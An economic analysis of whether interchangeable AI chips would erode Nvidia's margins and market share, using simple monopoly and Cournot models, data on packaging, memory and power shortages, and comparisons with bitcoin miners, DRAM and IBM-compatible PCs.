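Suppose buyers will take Q accelerators at a price of 100 − Q, and each one costs 15 to make. A monopolist's revenue is Q × (100 − Q), so selling one more unit adds about 100 − 2Q. The monopolist keeps selling until this equals the cost of 15, at 42.5 units and a price of 57.5. Its margin is then 74%, about the same as Nvidia's.

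Now suppose that every accelerator has to go through one packaging plant, which can handle only 40. A monopolist would sell all 40 at a price of 60. Ten companies with identical chips would also sell 40 in total, and buyers would still bid the price up to 60.

If the plant can package 60 units, the ten companies use all of its capacity because each still profits from another sale, and the price falls to 40. A monopolist leaves 17.5 units of capacity idle and keeps the price at 57.5.

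| Packaging capacity | Monopolist's price | Price with ten competing sellers | Reduction from competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 60 | none |
| 42.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | none |
| 60 | 57.5 | 40 | 30% |
| 85 | 57.5 | 15 | 74% |

Interchangeable chips therefore lower prices only when capacity exceeds what a monopolist would choose to sell. Above that point, the number of sellers also matters. Two sellers with 30 units of capacity each would leave a little of it unused, and the price would be about 43 instead of 40.

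The threshold depends on demand. If buyers' interest in AI fell and the price they would pay dropped to 70 − Q, a monopolist would sell only 27.5 units, at 42.5 each. The plant that could handle 40 would have unused capacity, and competing sellers would bring the price down to 30. Software that makes chips interchangeable could therefore have little effect on prices during a boom but lower them substantially afterward.

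### Who collects the rent

When only 40 accelerators can be made, each sells for 60, which is 45 more than it costs. The owner of the scarce manufacturing step may be able to take that 45 from the chip designers. If ten designers had identical chips and packaging were the scarce step, each would pay up to 45 extra per chip to have its chips packaged. The packaging plant's owner could therefore take the full 45, and buyers would still pay 60.

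An owner with plenty of packaging capacity could do nearly as well if it had no competitors, by charging a fee of 42.5 per chip on top of its costs. Competing designers would add no markup of their own, so they would sell 42.5 units at 57.5, the same quantity and price that a monopoly chip designer would choose if packaging were available at cost.

Competition among designers would still help buyers if the alternative were two monopolists, one in packaging and one in chips. Akimitsu recounts the economist Spengler's 1950 result that a chain of monopolies charges more than a single company that owns the whole chain. In the example, the packager would again charge 42.5, and the chip monopolist would add its own markup, bringing the price to 78.75. Interchangeable chips would remove the second markup and lower the price to 57.5.

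TSMC charges far less than a monopolist could. It is reportedly considering raising packaging prices by up to 20%, although it has not confirmed this. Epoch AI estimates that packaging accounts for about $1,100 of the cost of Nvidia's B200, so a 20% rise would add about $220 to the cost of a chip that sells for $30,000 or more. Advanced wafer prices could also rise by 5% to 10% in 2027. A customer that wants more than its allocation may pay up to 25% more on some of its costs.

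Memory makers have taken more. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress blamed "extreme pricing conditions in memory" for an expected fall in gross margin from 75% to 71% or 72%. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, so a fall of 3.3 percentage points from October's margin would reduce its gross profit by about $4.3 billion.

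Buyers will also pay part of the extra cost. Nvidia has been absorbing it on existing orders, but plans to raise its prices in the financial year ending in January 2028, Tom's Hardware reports. Switching to AMD would not let buyers avoid higher memory prices, because AMD's chips contain even more memory than Nvidia's.

### Packaging, wafers and memory in 2026

In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the company's CoWoS packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, TSMC was still short of capacity for packaging and for its 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

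TSMC is expanding quickly, but estimates of how quickly vary. TrendForce figures cited by Tom's Hardware put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, relays a slightly lower figure for 2027. Taiwanese press reports cited by TecnoAndroid project that capacity will rise from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. These are all industry estimates, and they differ mainly on whether capacity will double in one year or two.

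Making more wafers doesn't yield proportionally more accelerators, because fewer large packages fit on each wafer. AMD's MI455X package covers 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC also has to wait for equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's tools now take as long as eight months to arrive, up from three to six, and that by July the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated.

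Processor wafers are scarce partly because TSMC was slow to react to the AI boom. The boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder. SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to be unable to meet demand fully for at least two years. AI chips use just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and could use 86% in 2027.

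Phone makers also use N3, so weak demand for phones frees up wafers for AI chips. Moving a quarter of the phone makers' N3 wafers to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's Ironwood TPUs. At their rated 8-bit speeds of 17.5 and 4.6 petaflops, the Rubins would provide about 78% more computing power than the TPUs. When wafers are the bottleneck, a designer that gets more computing power from each one can afford to bid more for it, which favours Nvidia here.

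Memory production is also hard to expand, because HBM takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, and the newest type, HBM4, may take nearly four times as much. AMD dropped a plan to attach up to a terabyte of slower memory to each MI455X, and Shan and colleagues attribute the decision to tight memory supply.

Nvidia expects memory prices to rise further in 2027 and its overall supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Nvidia has an incentive to tell investors that supply is what limits its sales, but other evidence supports the claim. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the year to May 2026. Rental prices normally fall as chips age, so the rise suggests a real shortage.

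Nvidia's forecasts also give a rough idea of the size of the shortage. In August, Kress said that customers' plans implied Nvidia's sales would double in the next financial year, but that it could supply enough for only about 70% growth. Nvidia raised this to 75% in November. On those figures, it would meet about 88% of demand. The true shortage is probably smaller, because buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need.

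### Power and building sites

An electricity shortage limits chip buyers more than chip designers. In the United States, a new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008, according to 2024 data that Akimitsu cites. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and forecasts for 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said land, power and buildings are "often two to three years out", SiliconANGLE reports.

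An operator with a fixed supply of electricity will compare chips by the work they do per megawatt. If a rival chip does 20% less work per megawatt, a site filled with it produces a fifth less, and the operator has no spare power to run extra chips. A discount on the rival chip has to be worth more than that lost output. Nvidia benefits when its chips are the most efficient, as they were in June on Artificial Analysis' test of coding agents.

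But a severe enough power shortage could weaken Nvidia. If buyers had nowhere to plug in more chips, they would stop ordering them, and the factories might have capacity to spare. Competition among chip designers would then start to lower chip prices, even though computing power was still scarce.

Nvidia has begun to secure sites as well as parts. In August 2026, it gave guarantees for about 4.25 gigawatts of data centres that SB Energy is developing in Ohio, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. With some exceptions, the nine buildings will house only Nvidia's hardware, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI didn't, and its exposure could reach $105 billion. The first guarantee takes effect in the financial year ending in January 2029, and Nvidia has not yet had to pay anything.

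The site is more than twice the size of all the data centres OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.9 gigawatts in total. AMD could offer OpenAI cheaper chips with equally good software and still be unable to put many of them in those buildings.

### Nvidia's advance purchases

Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as saying the first increase was mainly for memory, and Nvidia gave the same explanation for the second.

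| Financial year (ends in January) | Purchases Nvidia has committed to |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

The figure for 2028 is close to the total Nvidia expects to need. Its results and forecasts imply revenue of about $424 billion in the 2027 financial year, and growth of 75% would bring this to about $740 billion in 2028. At a gross margin of 72% to 73%, the goods sold that year would cost Nvidia around $204 billion. The comparison is approximate, because Nvidia will use some parts from its existing stock and buy others for 2029, but it suggests that Nvidia had reserved most of a year's supply before the year began.

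Nvidia has also reserved capacity at smaller suppliers. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists nearly $3 billion in agreements with Amkor and billions in investments at SPIL, both packaging companies. Kinsus, which makes substrates, will increase the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level.

Such reservations can limit rivals' sales even when buyers want their chips. Suppose the packaging plant in the example can handle 40 units and Nvidia has booked 35. Its rivals can then sell only 5, however good or cheap their chips are. The price is 60 either way, so the booking determines each company's market share but not what buyers pay.

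A booking can raise prices once capacity is plentiful. If the plant can make 60 units and Nvidia has booked 45, rivals can sell 15. Nvidia earns the most by selling 35 and leaving 10 of its booked units unused, which keeps the price at 50 instead of 40. But this assumes Nvidia saves the full cost of 15 on each chip it doesn't make. If it had to pay that cost anyway, it would earn the most by selling 42.5, at a price of 42.5. Firm purchase commitments like Nvidia's therefore do more to limit rivals' sales than to raise prices, and if demand fell, they would give Nvidia a strong reason to cut prices.

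Rationing also makes moving software less worthwhile. The small company in the earlier porting example needed about 116 of the rival's chips to recover its costs in the first year. If the rival could supply only 50, the company would have no reason to start porting, even if it preferred the chip.

AMD can't easily match reservations of this size. Its data-centre business brought in $8.5 billion in its latest quarter, or $34 billion at an annual rate, and Nvidia's commitments are more than 11 times that. A memory maker deciding whether to build a factory would probably prefer the customer that can guarantee the largest purchases.

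Nvidia may have made the reservations only to meet its own needs. A company that plans to grow by 75% in a year has to order parts early, and the size of Nvidia's 2028 commitments suggests that it intends to use what it orders. Its orders may also lead suppliers to build factories they wouldn't otherwise have built, and rivals may eventually be able to use some of the new capacity. Kress said Nvidia could pay suppliers in advance to speed up their expansion.

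So far, Nvidia hasn't prevented its rivals from getting manufacturing capacity. Chen reports that Amazon recently obtained more of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall. But the bank attributes the change to demand for processors that support AI agents, so some of AMD's extra packaging may go to ordinary server processors instead of accelerators.

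### Other ways to widen supply

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that rivals could use different memory makers, factories and process generations from Nvidia's, or design chips that need less of whatever is scarce.

Samsung is the obvious candidate, since it makes both memory and leading-edge processors. But it is already one of the three HBM makers and also sells to Nvidia, so AMD doesn't increase the world's supply by buying from it. Shan and colleagues report that Microsoft stopped buying AMD's accelerators after the MI300X, partly because Samsung's 2023 memory was unreliable and partly because of AMD's software. Microsoft skipped the next two models before returning for the MI455X. Samsung makes the processors for none of the main accelerators listed at the start of this section.

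Intel offers more new capacity. Its EMIB-T packaging connects chips through small bridges inside the substrate, so it doesn't need an interposer. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid estimate that its capacity could be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. The 2028 estimate is about a sixth of the capacity TSMC may have by then. If Intel and TSMC were the only two packagers, TSMC's share would still be about 86%.

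That would be a useful addition, and EMIB-T suits the custom chips that Google and Amazon design. But a packager can't supply the processors and memory that go into the package. Amkor and ASE, which are also taking on work that TSMC has no room for, face the same limit. Chen (2026) says the overflow has also reached other chip factories and testing companies, in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*. Nvidia is also looking for extra capacity, as its agreement with Amkor shows.

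Google has gone furthest in using several design partners. It designed Ironwood with Broadcom, which is also working on the next training chip, while MediaTek is working on the next inference chip. Google is also in talks with Marvell, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026). Having more partners strengthens Google's bargaining position. MediaTek has already supplied parts of Ironwood for 20% to 30% less than the alternatives.

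All of those chips still go to TSMC, though. MediaTek has reportedly asked it for seven times as much CoWoS packaging capacity to fill Google's orders. The Next Web reports that Google expects to ship 4.3 million TPUs in 2026 and more than 35 million in 2028, an eightfold increase. If the Taiwanese estimates are right, TSMC and Intel together will have only about 2.3 times TSMC's current packaging capacity by the end of 2028. Google could reach its target only by taking a much larger share of that capacity or using smaller packages, which the inference chip's simpler design may allow.

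Using a different process generation helps a little. AMD's MI455X doesn't compete for N3 wafers because it uses N2, but TSMC is short of N2 as well. Design choices can also relieve one shortage while making another worse. The MI455X uses 12 stacks of memory and Rubin uses 8, so 1,200 stacks are enough for 150 Rubins but only 100 MI455Xs. But AMD runs each memory connection at 7.6 gigabits per second, compared with 10.7 for Nvidia. Memory makers had to rework their HBM4 to reach Nvidia's speed, so AMD may be able to use memory that is too slow for Rubin.

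Some chips don't use HBM. Groq's and Cerebras's chips keep data in fast memory on the processor itself, which suits quick responses but holds far less data than HBM. AMD has announced a partnership with Cerebras to serve models at high speed. Nvidia also uses this approach through a partnership with Groq, and was already producing Groq's chips in August.

Premise 4 is true only in the sense that Google, Amazon and AMD can each deliver more chips every year. For prices to fall, the industry as a whole has to make more chips than a monopolist would want to sell, and Nvidia forecasts that its supply bottleneck will last until at least January 2028. A fall in demand could end the bottleneck sooner. Until then, a rival that gets more of TSMC's packaging capacity will mostly take sales from another designer.

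## Whether interchangeable products end dominance: bitcoin miners, memory chips and PCs

According to premise 5, Nvidia's margin and market share would both fall if software made all AI chips interchangeable and factories had spare capacity. Economic theory and the history of bitcoin mining machines, memory chips and personal computers support the fall in margin more strongly than the fall in share.

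### Competing on price and competing on quantity

Economists call the fiercest form of price competition Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In this model, two companies sell identical goods, each can supply the whole market, and every buyer picks the cheaper one. If both can make a unit for 15, each undercuts the other until the price reaches 15, so two sellers are enough to eliminate the margin.

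A cost advantage changes the result. If one company's cost is 15 and the other's is 20, the company with the lower cost can charge just under 20 and win the whole market, though with a margin of only about 25%.

In the Cournot model, each company instead chooses how many units to make, and the price settles at the level that sells them all. Making one more unit brings in the price P but slightly lowers the price of the company's other units. The company stops expanding when the extra revenue no longer exceeds the unit's cost c, which happens when

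(P − c) / P = s / e

The left side is the company's margin, s is its market share, and e is the percentage fall in the whole market's purchases when the price rises by 1%. A company with a large share limits its output more because it loses more revenue when the price falls.

Nvidia's share is roughly 62.5% and its margin is roughly 75%, which gives an e of 0.83. If its share fell to 40% and e stayed the same, its margin would fall to 48%. Its price would fall by 52%, from four times its cost to 1.9 times.

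This calculation attributes the whole margin to market power. If scarce capacity explained half of it, e would be 1.67, and the half due to market power would fall only from 37.5% to 24%.

The same formula gives implausible results for Nvidia's rivals. It implies that AMD, with a 4.1% share, earns a margin of 5% and so has a cost per unit of computing 3.8 times Nvidia's, although both companies use the same manufacturer and memory makers. It implies a margin of 30% on Google's TPUs, half of what Epoch AI estimates Broadcom earns on them. The model leaves out software and limited supply, which explain AMD's small share better than high costs do.

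It also assumes that all buyers pay the same price and that every seller wants to maximise its profit on chips. The largest buyers of AI chips negotiate discounts, and Google designs TPUs mainly for its own use. But Cournot's model is probably closer to the chip business than Bertrand's. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that companies can end up with Cournot's prices if they must commit to capacity before they set prices. Chip designers reserve manufacturing capacity long before they sell the chips.

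### How many sellers can survive

Neither model includes product design costs. In the earlier packaging capacity example, buyers want Q units at a price of 100 − Q, and each unit costs 15 to make. Suppose now that capacity is plentiful. If each generation costs a company 100 to design, seven Cournot competitors can recover that cost, and the price is about 26. If design costs 400, only three can, and the price is about 36.

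Under Bertrand competition, a second seller would push the price down to 15, and neither company would recover its design cost. So only one would stay in the market, and it could charge the monopoly price of 57.5. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that tougher price competition can leave a market with fewer sellers for this reason.

AI chips are expensive to design, which puts rivals that sell fewer chips than Nvidia at a disadvantage. Suppose a new generation costs $10 billion to develop. A company that sells 5 million chips has to recover $2,000 on each, while a company that sells 500,000 has to recover $20,000. If both can make a chip for $6,400, about what a B200 costs to make, then at a price of $10,000 the larger company earns $1,600 per chip and the smaller one loses $16,400. Google and Amazon are less exposed because they can recover design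 costs by using the chips themselves.

### Bitcoin mining machines

Hotz's own example of a commodity is the bitcoin mining machine, which competes for new coins. Yet one Chinese company, Bitmain, dominates the market for these machines. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed mining companies about the machines they were running in June 2024. Bitmain's machines provided 82% of the surveyed companies' computing power, MicroBT's 15% and Canaan's 2.1%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for those shares is about 6,950, compared with about 4,600 for AI chips.

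The survey covered nearly half of the bitcoin network, but three-quarters of the computing power it recorded was in the United States, and it included no data on machines in China. Bitmain's worldwide share could therefore be quite different from 82%.

Earlier observers had expected more competition. The Block's *Chinese bitcoin miners control 65% of the crypto network's processing power* cites estimates by the investment company CoinShares that Bitmain's share fell from about 70% to 66% in 2019. According to Wu's summary, the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX also saw Bitmain losing ground to MicroBT and Canaan but expected the industry to consolidate further. Bitmain clearly kept its lead, but these figures don't show how much its share has changed since, because the methods differ.

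Software lock-in can't explain that lead. Only 44% of the computing power in the Cambridge survey ran on the manufacturer's firmware, the software that controls the machine. Most of the rest used firmware from other companies or the miners' own.

Energy efficiency is a better explanation, because electricity makes up more than 80% of miners' cash operating costs. At the survey's median electricity price of $45 per megawatt-hour, powering an average machine costs about $1,110 a year for every 100 trillion hashes per second. A machine that is 20% more efficient saves about $220 a year for the same computing power. Since the machines do the same work, a buyer has little reason to choose the less efficient one unless a lower price makes up the difference.

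New competitors need a lot of capital, expert engineers and access to a chip factory. The earliest specialised mining chips used a 130-nanometre process, and the newest in 2024 used a 3-nanometre one, which costs far more to design for. TheEnergyMag's *Estimating Bitcoin’s Hashprice and ASIC Market Growth* (2025) reports that slower progress in chips has let new companies, including Block, Auradine and Bitdeer, enter since 2022. Smaller improvements between generations give newcomers more time to catch up.

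Margins have fallen much further than Bitmain's dominance has. Yang Zuoxing, who founded MicroBT's WhatsMiner brand, said that gross margins in the industry's good periods fell from 80–90% in 2017 to 20–30% in 2025, according to 吴说区块链's *吴说 7 月矿业资讯* (2026). At those margins, machines that once sold for five to ten times their cost would now sell for less than one and a half times. Yang was encouraging miners to move into AI, so he had a reason to make mining sound unattractive. Weaker demand may also explain part of the fall, because the bitcoin network halved its payout of new coins in 2024. Even so, the figures suggest that a dominant company can face strong pressure on prices. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that high concentration may mean only that efficient companies have won customers.

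AI chips differ from mining machines in two ways. The bitcoin calculation hasn't changed since 2009, so engineers can build a chip that does nothing else, whereas AI models keep changing and buyers value a chip that can run the next model. Cheaper mining machines also only divide the same payout of coins among more machines, while cheaper AI chips could make new uses of AI worthwhile, which would leave room for more sellers.

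### Memory chips

DRAM is the ordinary working memory in computers, and high-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM chips. Manufacturers follow common standards, so a computer maker can usually replace one company's DRAM with another's. Samsung nevertheless had 38% of DRAM revenue between July and September 2026, SK Hynix 29% and Micron 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). The Chinese company CXMT had 9%. Those shares give an index of about 2,800, lower than for AI chips but well above the American threshold for high concentration.

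The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Increases DRAM Market Share to 44% in Q3* reported that the same three companies had 94% of the market in the third quarter of 2021. Their ranking is less stable than their combined share. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows that SK Hynix's share fell from 39% to 25% in the year to mid-2026, while Samsung overtook it and CXMT's share rose from 4% to 10%.

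Memory chip makers' profits swing much more than Nvidia's. In the first quarter of 2023, during a glut, SK hynix had an operating loss equal to 67% of its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, during the current shortage, it had an operating profit equal to 80% of its revenue (SK hynix, 2026). Nvidia's operating margin was 67% in its latest quarter, so SK hynix earned more operating profit per dollar of sales, even though it sells a standardised product and has less than a third of the market.

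Prices explain nearly all of that. DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025) to $192.6 billion a year later (聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*). The amount of memory shipped rose by only 4% over the same period, according to TecnoAndroid's *CXMT scende al 9% nelle DRAM, Samsung accelera sulla produzione*, which uses a different research firm's data. Together, the figures imply that the average price per bit rose about 4.5-fold.

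Gluts helped reduce the number of sellers. A memory factory costs billions of dollars whether or not it runs, so its owner keeps producing as long as the price covers the cost of the next chip. When every company does this, prices can fall too low to pay for the factories. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009. Japan's Elpida filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012, and Micron bought it the following year.

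Some of the sellers have also colluded. Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002 and agreed to pay fines totaling $729 million. In 2010, the European Commission fined nine manufacturers €331 million over a similar cartel. Micron took part but avoided fines by cooperating with the authorities. Collusion is easier when a few companies sell a standard product, because they need to agree on fewer prices and can quickly notice when one of them cheats. High prices alone don't prove collusion, though, and American courts dismissed a later lawsuit over the price rises of 2016 to 2018.

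New sellers can still enter when prices are high. CXMT's revenue doubled in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Smaller companies such as Nanya and Winbond also grew quickly by selling older types of memory that the three largest companies are abandoning. But a new generation of memory, like a new generation of mining machines, helps the companies that are ready to make it. Counterpoint expects CXMT to lose share as the Korean companies deliver more HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory.

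TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* finds that large buyers are signing more long-term contracts, so the next glut may be milder. SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to such contracts.

Nvidia doesn't own chip factories, so in the past it could respond to weak demand by ordering less. That would make a price collapse less likely than in memory chips. But its advance purchases now make it more like a memory maker that has already paid for its factories.

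### IBM-compatible PCs

IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981. To finish it quickly, IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to license the system to other companies. The main part IBM owned was the BIOS, a small program that starts the computer and connects the operating system to the hardware.

Compaq's engineers wrote a substitute for IBM's BIOS without copying its code, and the company began selling a compatible computer in 1983. From 1984, any manufacturer could license a compatible BIOS from Phoenix, a software company. Dozens of companies then sold machines that ran the same programs as IBM's.

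In 1981, IBM's PC with a screen and one disk drive cost about $3,000. In 1997, Compaq sold a far more powerful computer for $999 without the screen. Better and cheaper components explain much of the fall in price, as they do for AI chips, but competition made PC makers pass the savings on to buyers.

IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a new design for the slots that hold expansion cards, and it charged competitors to use the design. Compaq and other manufacturers agreed on their own alternative. When IBM agreed to sell its PC business to Lenovo in 2004, it had only about 5% or 6% of the world market. The business had lost nearly $1 billion in three and a half years.

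Intel and Microsoft kept their prices up because a compatible computer still needed a compatible processor and operating system. IBM had made Intel license its designs to other manufacturers, including AMD, so that IBM wouldn't depend on one supplier. But Intel refused to give AMD the design for its 386 processor in 1985, and AMD didn't sell its own version until 1991. A federal judge found in 1999 that Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs had been above 90% throughout the previous decade.

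The difference in profits lasted for years. In their 2005 financial years, Microsoft's operating profit was about 37% of revenue and Intel's was 31%. Dell, then the largest PC maker, earned less than 9%.

Nvidia's position is closer to Intel's and Microsoft's than to IBM's. Dell and Supermicro already compete to build servers around Nvidia's chips, and most of the profit goes to Nvidia. CUDA is much harder to imitate than IBM's BIOS, which fit into 8 kilobytes and changed little.

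### Where the profit would move

If AI chips became interchangeable, some of Nvidia's profit would go to buyers, but suppliers that are hard to replace could take part of it. Hotz alludes to this in his investor deck by quoting the advice "commoditize your complement", which he attributes to someone on Twitter. A company benefits when the products people buy alongside its own get cheaper. Hotz planned to move from assembling computers to designing chips and eventually to building factories, and he expected to keep "5-50% depending on market conditions".

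Memory makers are already taking a larger share of AI spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash storage will account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending rises 98% and 50% in those years. For every $100 these companies spent in 2025, they would spend $93 on memory and $105 on everything else in 2026, then $202 on memory and $95 on everything else in 2027.

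That forecast may be too high. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% over roughly the same year, which is hard to reconcile with falling spending on everything except memory. The two are partly compatible, because some of Nvidia's revenue pays for the memory in its products.

Competition among chip designers would also make chip prices more sensitive to the price of memory. As Akimitsu explains, a 1% rise in an input's price raises a product's cost by the input's percentage share of that cost, divided by 100. Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, so a 10% rise in its price adds 6.3% to that cost. Nvidia charges about four times its costs, so it could pass on the whole increase by raising its price 1.6%. If competition had already pushed the price down to the cost of the parts, it would have to rise 6.3%.

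### Which market AI chips most resemble

| Market | What buyers can interchange | What is hard to replace | What happened to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miners | whole machines | efficient chip designs and access to factories | Bitmain kept its lead while industry margins fell |
| Memory | chips built to the same standard | factories | the lead changes hands among a few companies |
| PCs | complete computers | the processor and operating system | IBM lost its lead and sold the business |

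During the present shortage, AI chips resemble memory chips, because sellers can charge high prices even for products that have substitutes. If capacity becomes plentiful, the best precedent is probably the PC processor. AMD's processors run the same programs as Intel's, so a buyer can usually switch without porting any code, which is close to what Hotz wants for AI.

Intel still dominated the market for decades after AMD introduced its version of the 386. In 2017, Intel sold about 99% of the processors of this type used in servers. It then fell behind in manufacturing, while AMD moved its most advanced processors to TSMC. By 2025, AMD accounted for more than a quarter of server processors sold, according to Mercury Research. Intel's gross margin fell from 62% in 2017 to 33% in 2024, although factory costs and large write-downs caused part of that fall.

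Compatibility let customers leave Intel, but large numbers left only when AMD had a better product. Intel's history probably understates the competition Nvidia would face, because Intel's patents and licences kept almost everyone except AMD out of the market. Any chip designer could make chips that run portable AI software, including Google and Amazon, which don't need to make a profit on each chip. But Nvidia is less likely than Intel was to fall behind its rivals in manufacturing, because Nvidia and its rivals all depend on TSMC.

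Premise 5 is therefore more likely to be right about Nvidia's margin than about its market share. If chips were interchangeable and factories had spare capacity, Nvidia could charge a premium only up to the value of the power, space and time its chips saved buyers. It could still outsell its rivals by having the best chip in each generation. Its market share would be most at risk if chip progress slowed, because rivals would then have time to catch up.

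## How rival chips have affected Nvidia's prices and conduct

Since October 2025, Google, AMD and Amazon have agreed to supply the largest AI developers with over 20 gigawatts of chips, yet Nvidia's prices have gone up. Competition has so far had less effect on Nvidia's prices than on the terms it offers a few large customers and on which companies it invests in and buys.

### Orders and deliveries

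AI companies state the size of large chip orders in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, counting what the chips and their supporting equipment draw. The sizes below come from the companies' announcements, and several are upper limits.

| Buyer and chips | Announced | Size | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google TPU | October 2025 | up to 1 million chips, over 1 GW | due to start running in 2026 |
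| Anthropic, Google TPU | April 2026 | several GW | due from 2027 |
| OpenAI, AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW | first GW due to start in late 2026 |
| Meta, AMD | February 2026 | 6 GW | first GW due to start in late 2026 |
| Anthropic, AMD | by July 2026 | 2 GW | Anthropic was testing its software in July |
| OpenAI, Amazon Trainium | February 2026 | 2 GW | spread over several years |
| Anthropic, Amazon Trainium | April 2026 | up to 5 GW | nearly 1 GW due by the end of 2026 |

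In its first TPU order, Anthropic is buying 400,000 Ironwood chips in finished racks from Broadcom for about $10 billion and renting another 600,000 from Google for an estimated $42 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. That is about $25,000 for each chip it buys and $70,000 for each one it rents. At the estimated rent of $1.60 an hour, $70,000 pays for about five years. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the rent also covers electricity, buildings and Google's profit.

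AMD has yet to deliver most of the 14 GW of chips that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have ordered. It told investors to expect "double-digit billions" of dollars in revenue per gigawatt, which means at least $10 billion. Its data-centre business took in $6.7 billion in the quarter to June 2026, as Mint reports, and $8.5 billion in the following quarter. Even if all of that had come from these three customers, it would have paid for at most about 1.5 GW. The true figure must be much lower, because the revenue includes server processors and sales to other customers.

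Adding up announcements can also count the same chips twice. Microsoft has said it will install AMD's MI455X racks, but Shan and colleagues believe OpenAI will be the main user, so the racks may be part of OpenAI's 6 GW.

Meta's order may take less business from Nvidia than its size suggests. Most of it is for a cut-down version of the MI455X, which Meta's engineers chose for the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Shan and colleagues report that TBD Lab, the Meta group that develops large language models, has no interest in it and would much prefer Nvidia's Rubin.

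Amazon has delivered more. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Mint reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company's chip operation would have annual revenue of more than $25 billion if it were a separate business. That figure includes ordinary server processors, and much of it is for chips that Amazon uses in its own cloud.

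These orders help explain why JPMorgan put Nvidia's share of future deals with leading developers at only 39%. But most of the chips haven't arrived, so their main effect on Nvidia in 2026 has been to let its customers threaten to buy elsewhere.

### The claim that OpenAI saved 30%

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues claimed that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet without running any TPUs. They argued that Nvidia was protecting its position at the leading AI laboratories by investing in them instead of cutting prices. A price cut would have lowered Nvidia's gross margin and alarmed its shareholders.

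Publicly available figures give almost the same percentage. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed 10 GW of Nvidia systems, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently told investors that a one-gigawatt data centre contained about $35 billion of Nvidia's products. The investment would be about 29% of that amount. Patel and colleagues may have used different inputs, but any estimate of this kind has to treat Nvidia's investment as a discount.

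An investment is a price cut only to the extent that Nvidia pays more for the shares than they are worth. If Nvidia pays $10 billion and receives shares worth V, in billions of dollars, the discount on $35 billion of products is

(10 − V) / 35

| Value of the shares Nvidia receives for $10 billion | Effective discount |
|---|---|
| nothing | 29% |
| $5 billion | 14% |
| $8 billion | 6% |
| $10 billion | none |

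The 30% figure therefore holds only if OpenAI's shares are worthless, which is a strange assumption because other investors were eager to buy them. In exchange for the money, OpenAI's existing shareholders also end up owning a smaller part of the company.

Nvidia's offer could still have been valuable to OpenAI even if Nvidia paid no more than a fair price for the shares. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned, and few other investors could have promised $100 billion. Nvidia's promise may also have made it easier to borrow the rest of the money for the data centres. But the benefits of cheaper finance are much harder to value than a discount on a chip.

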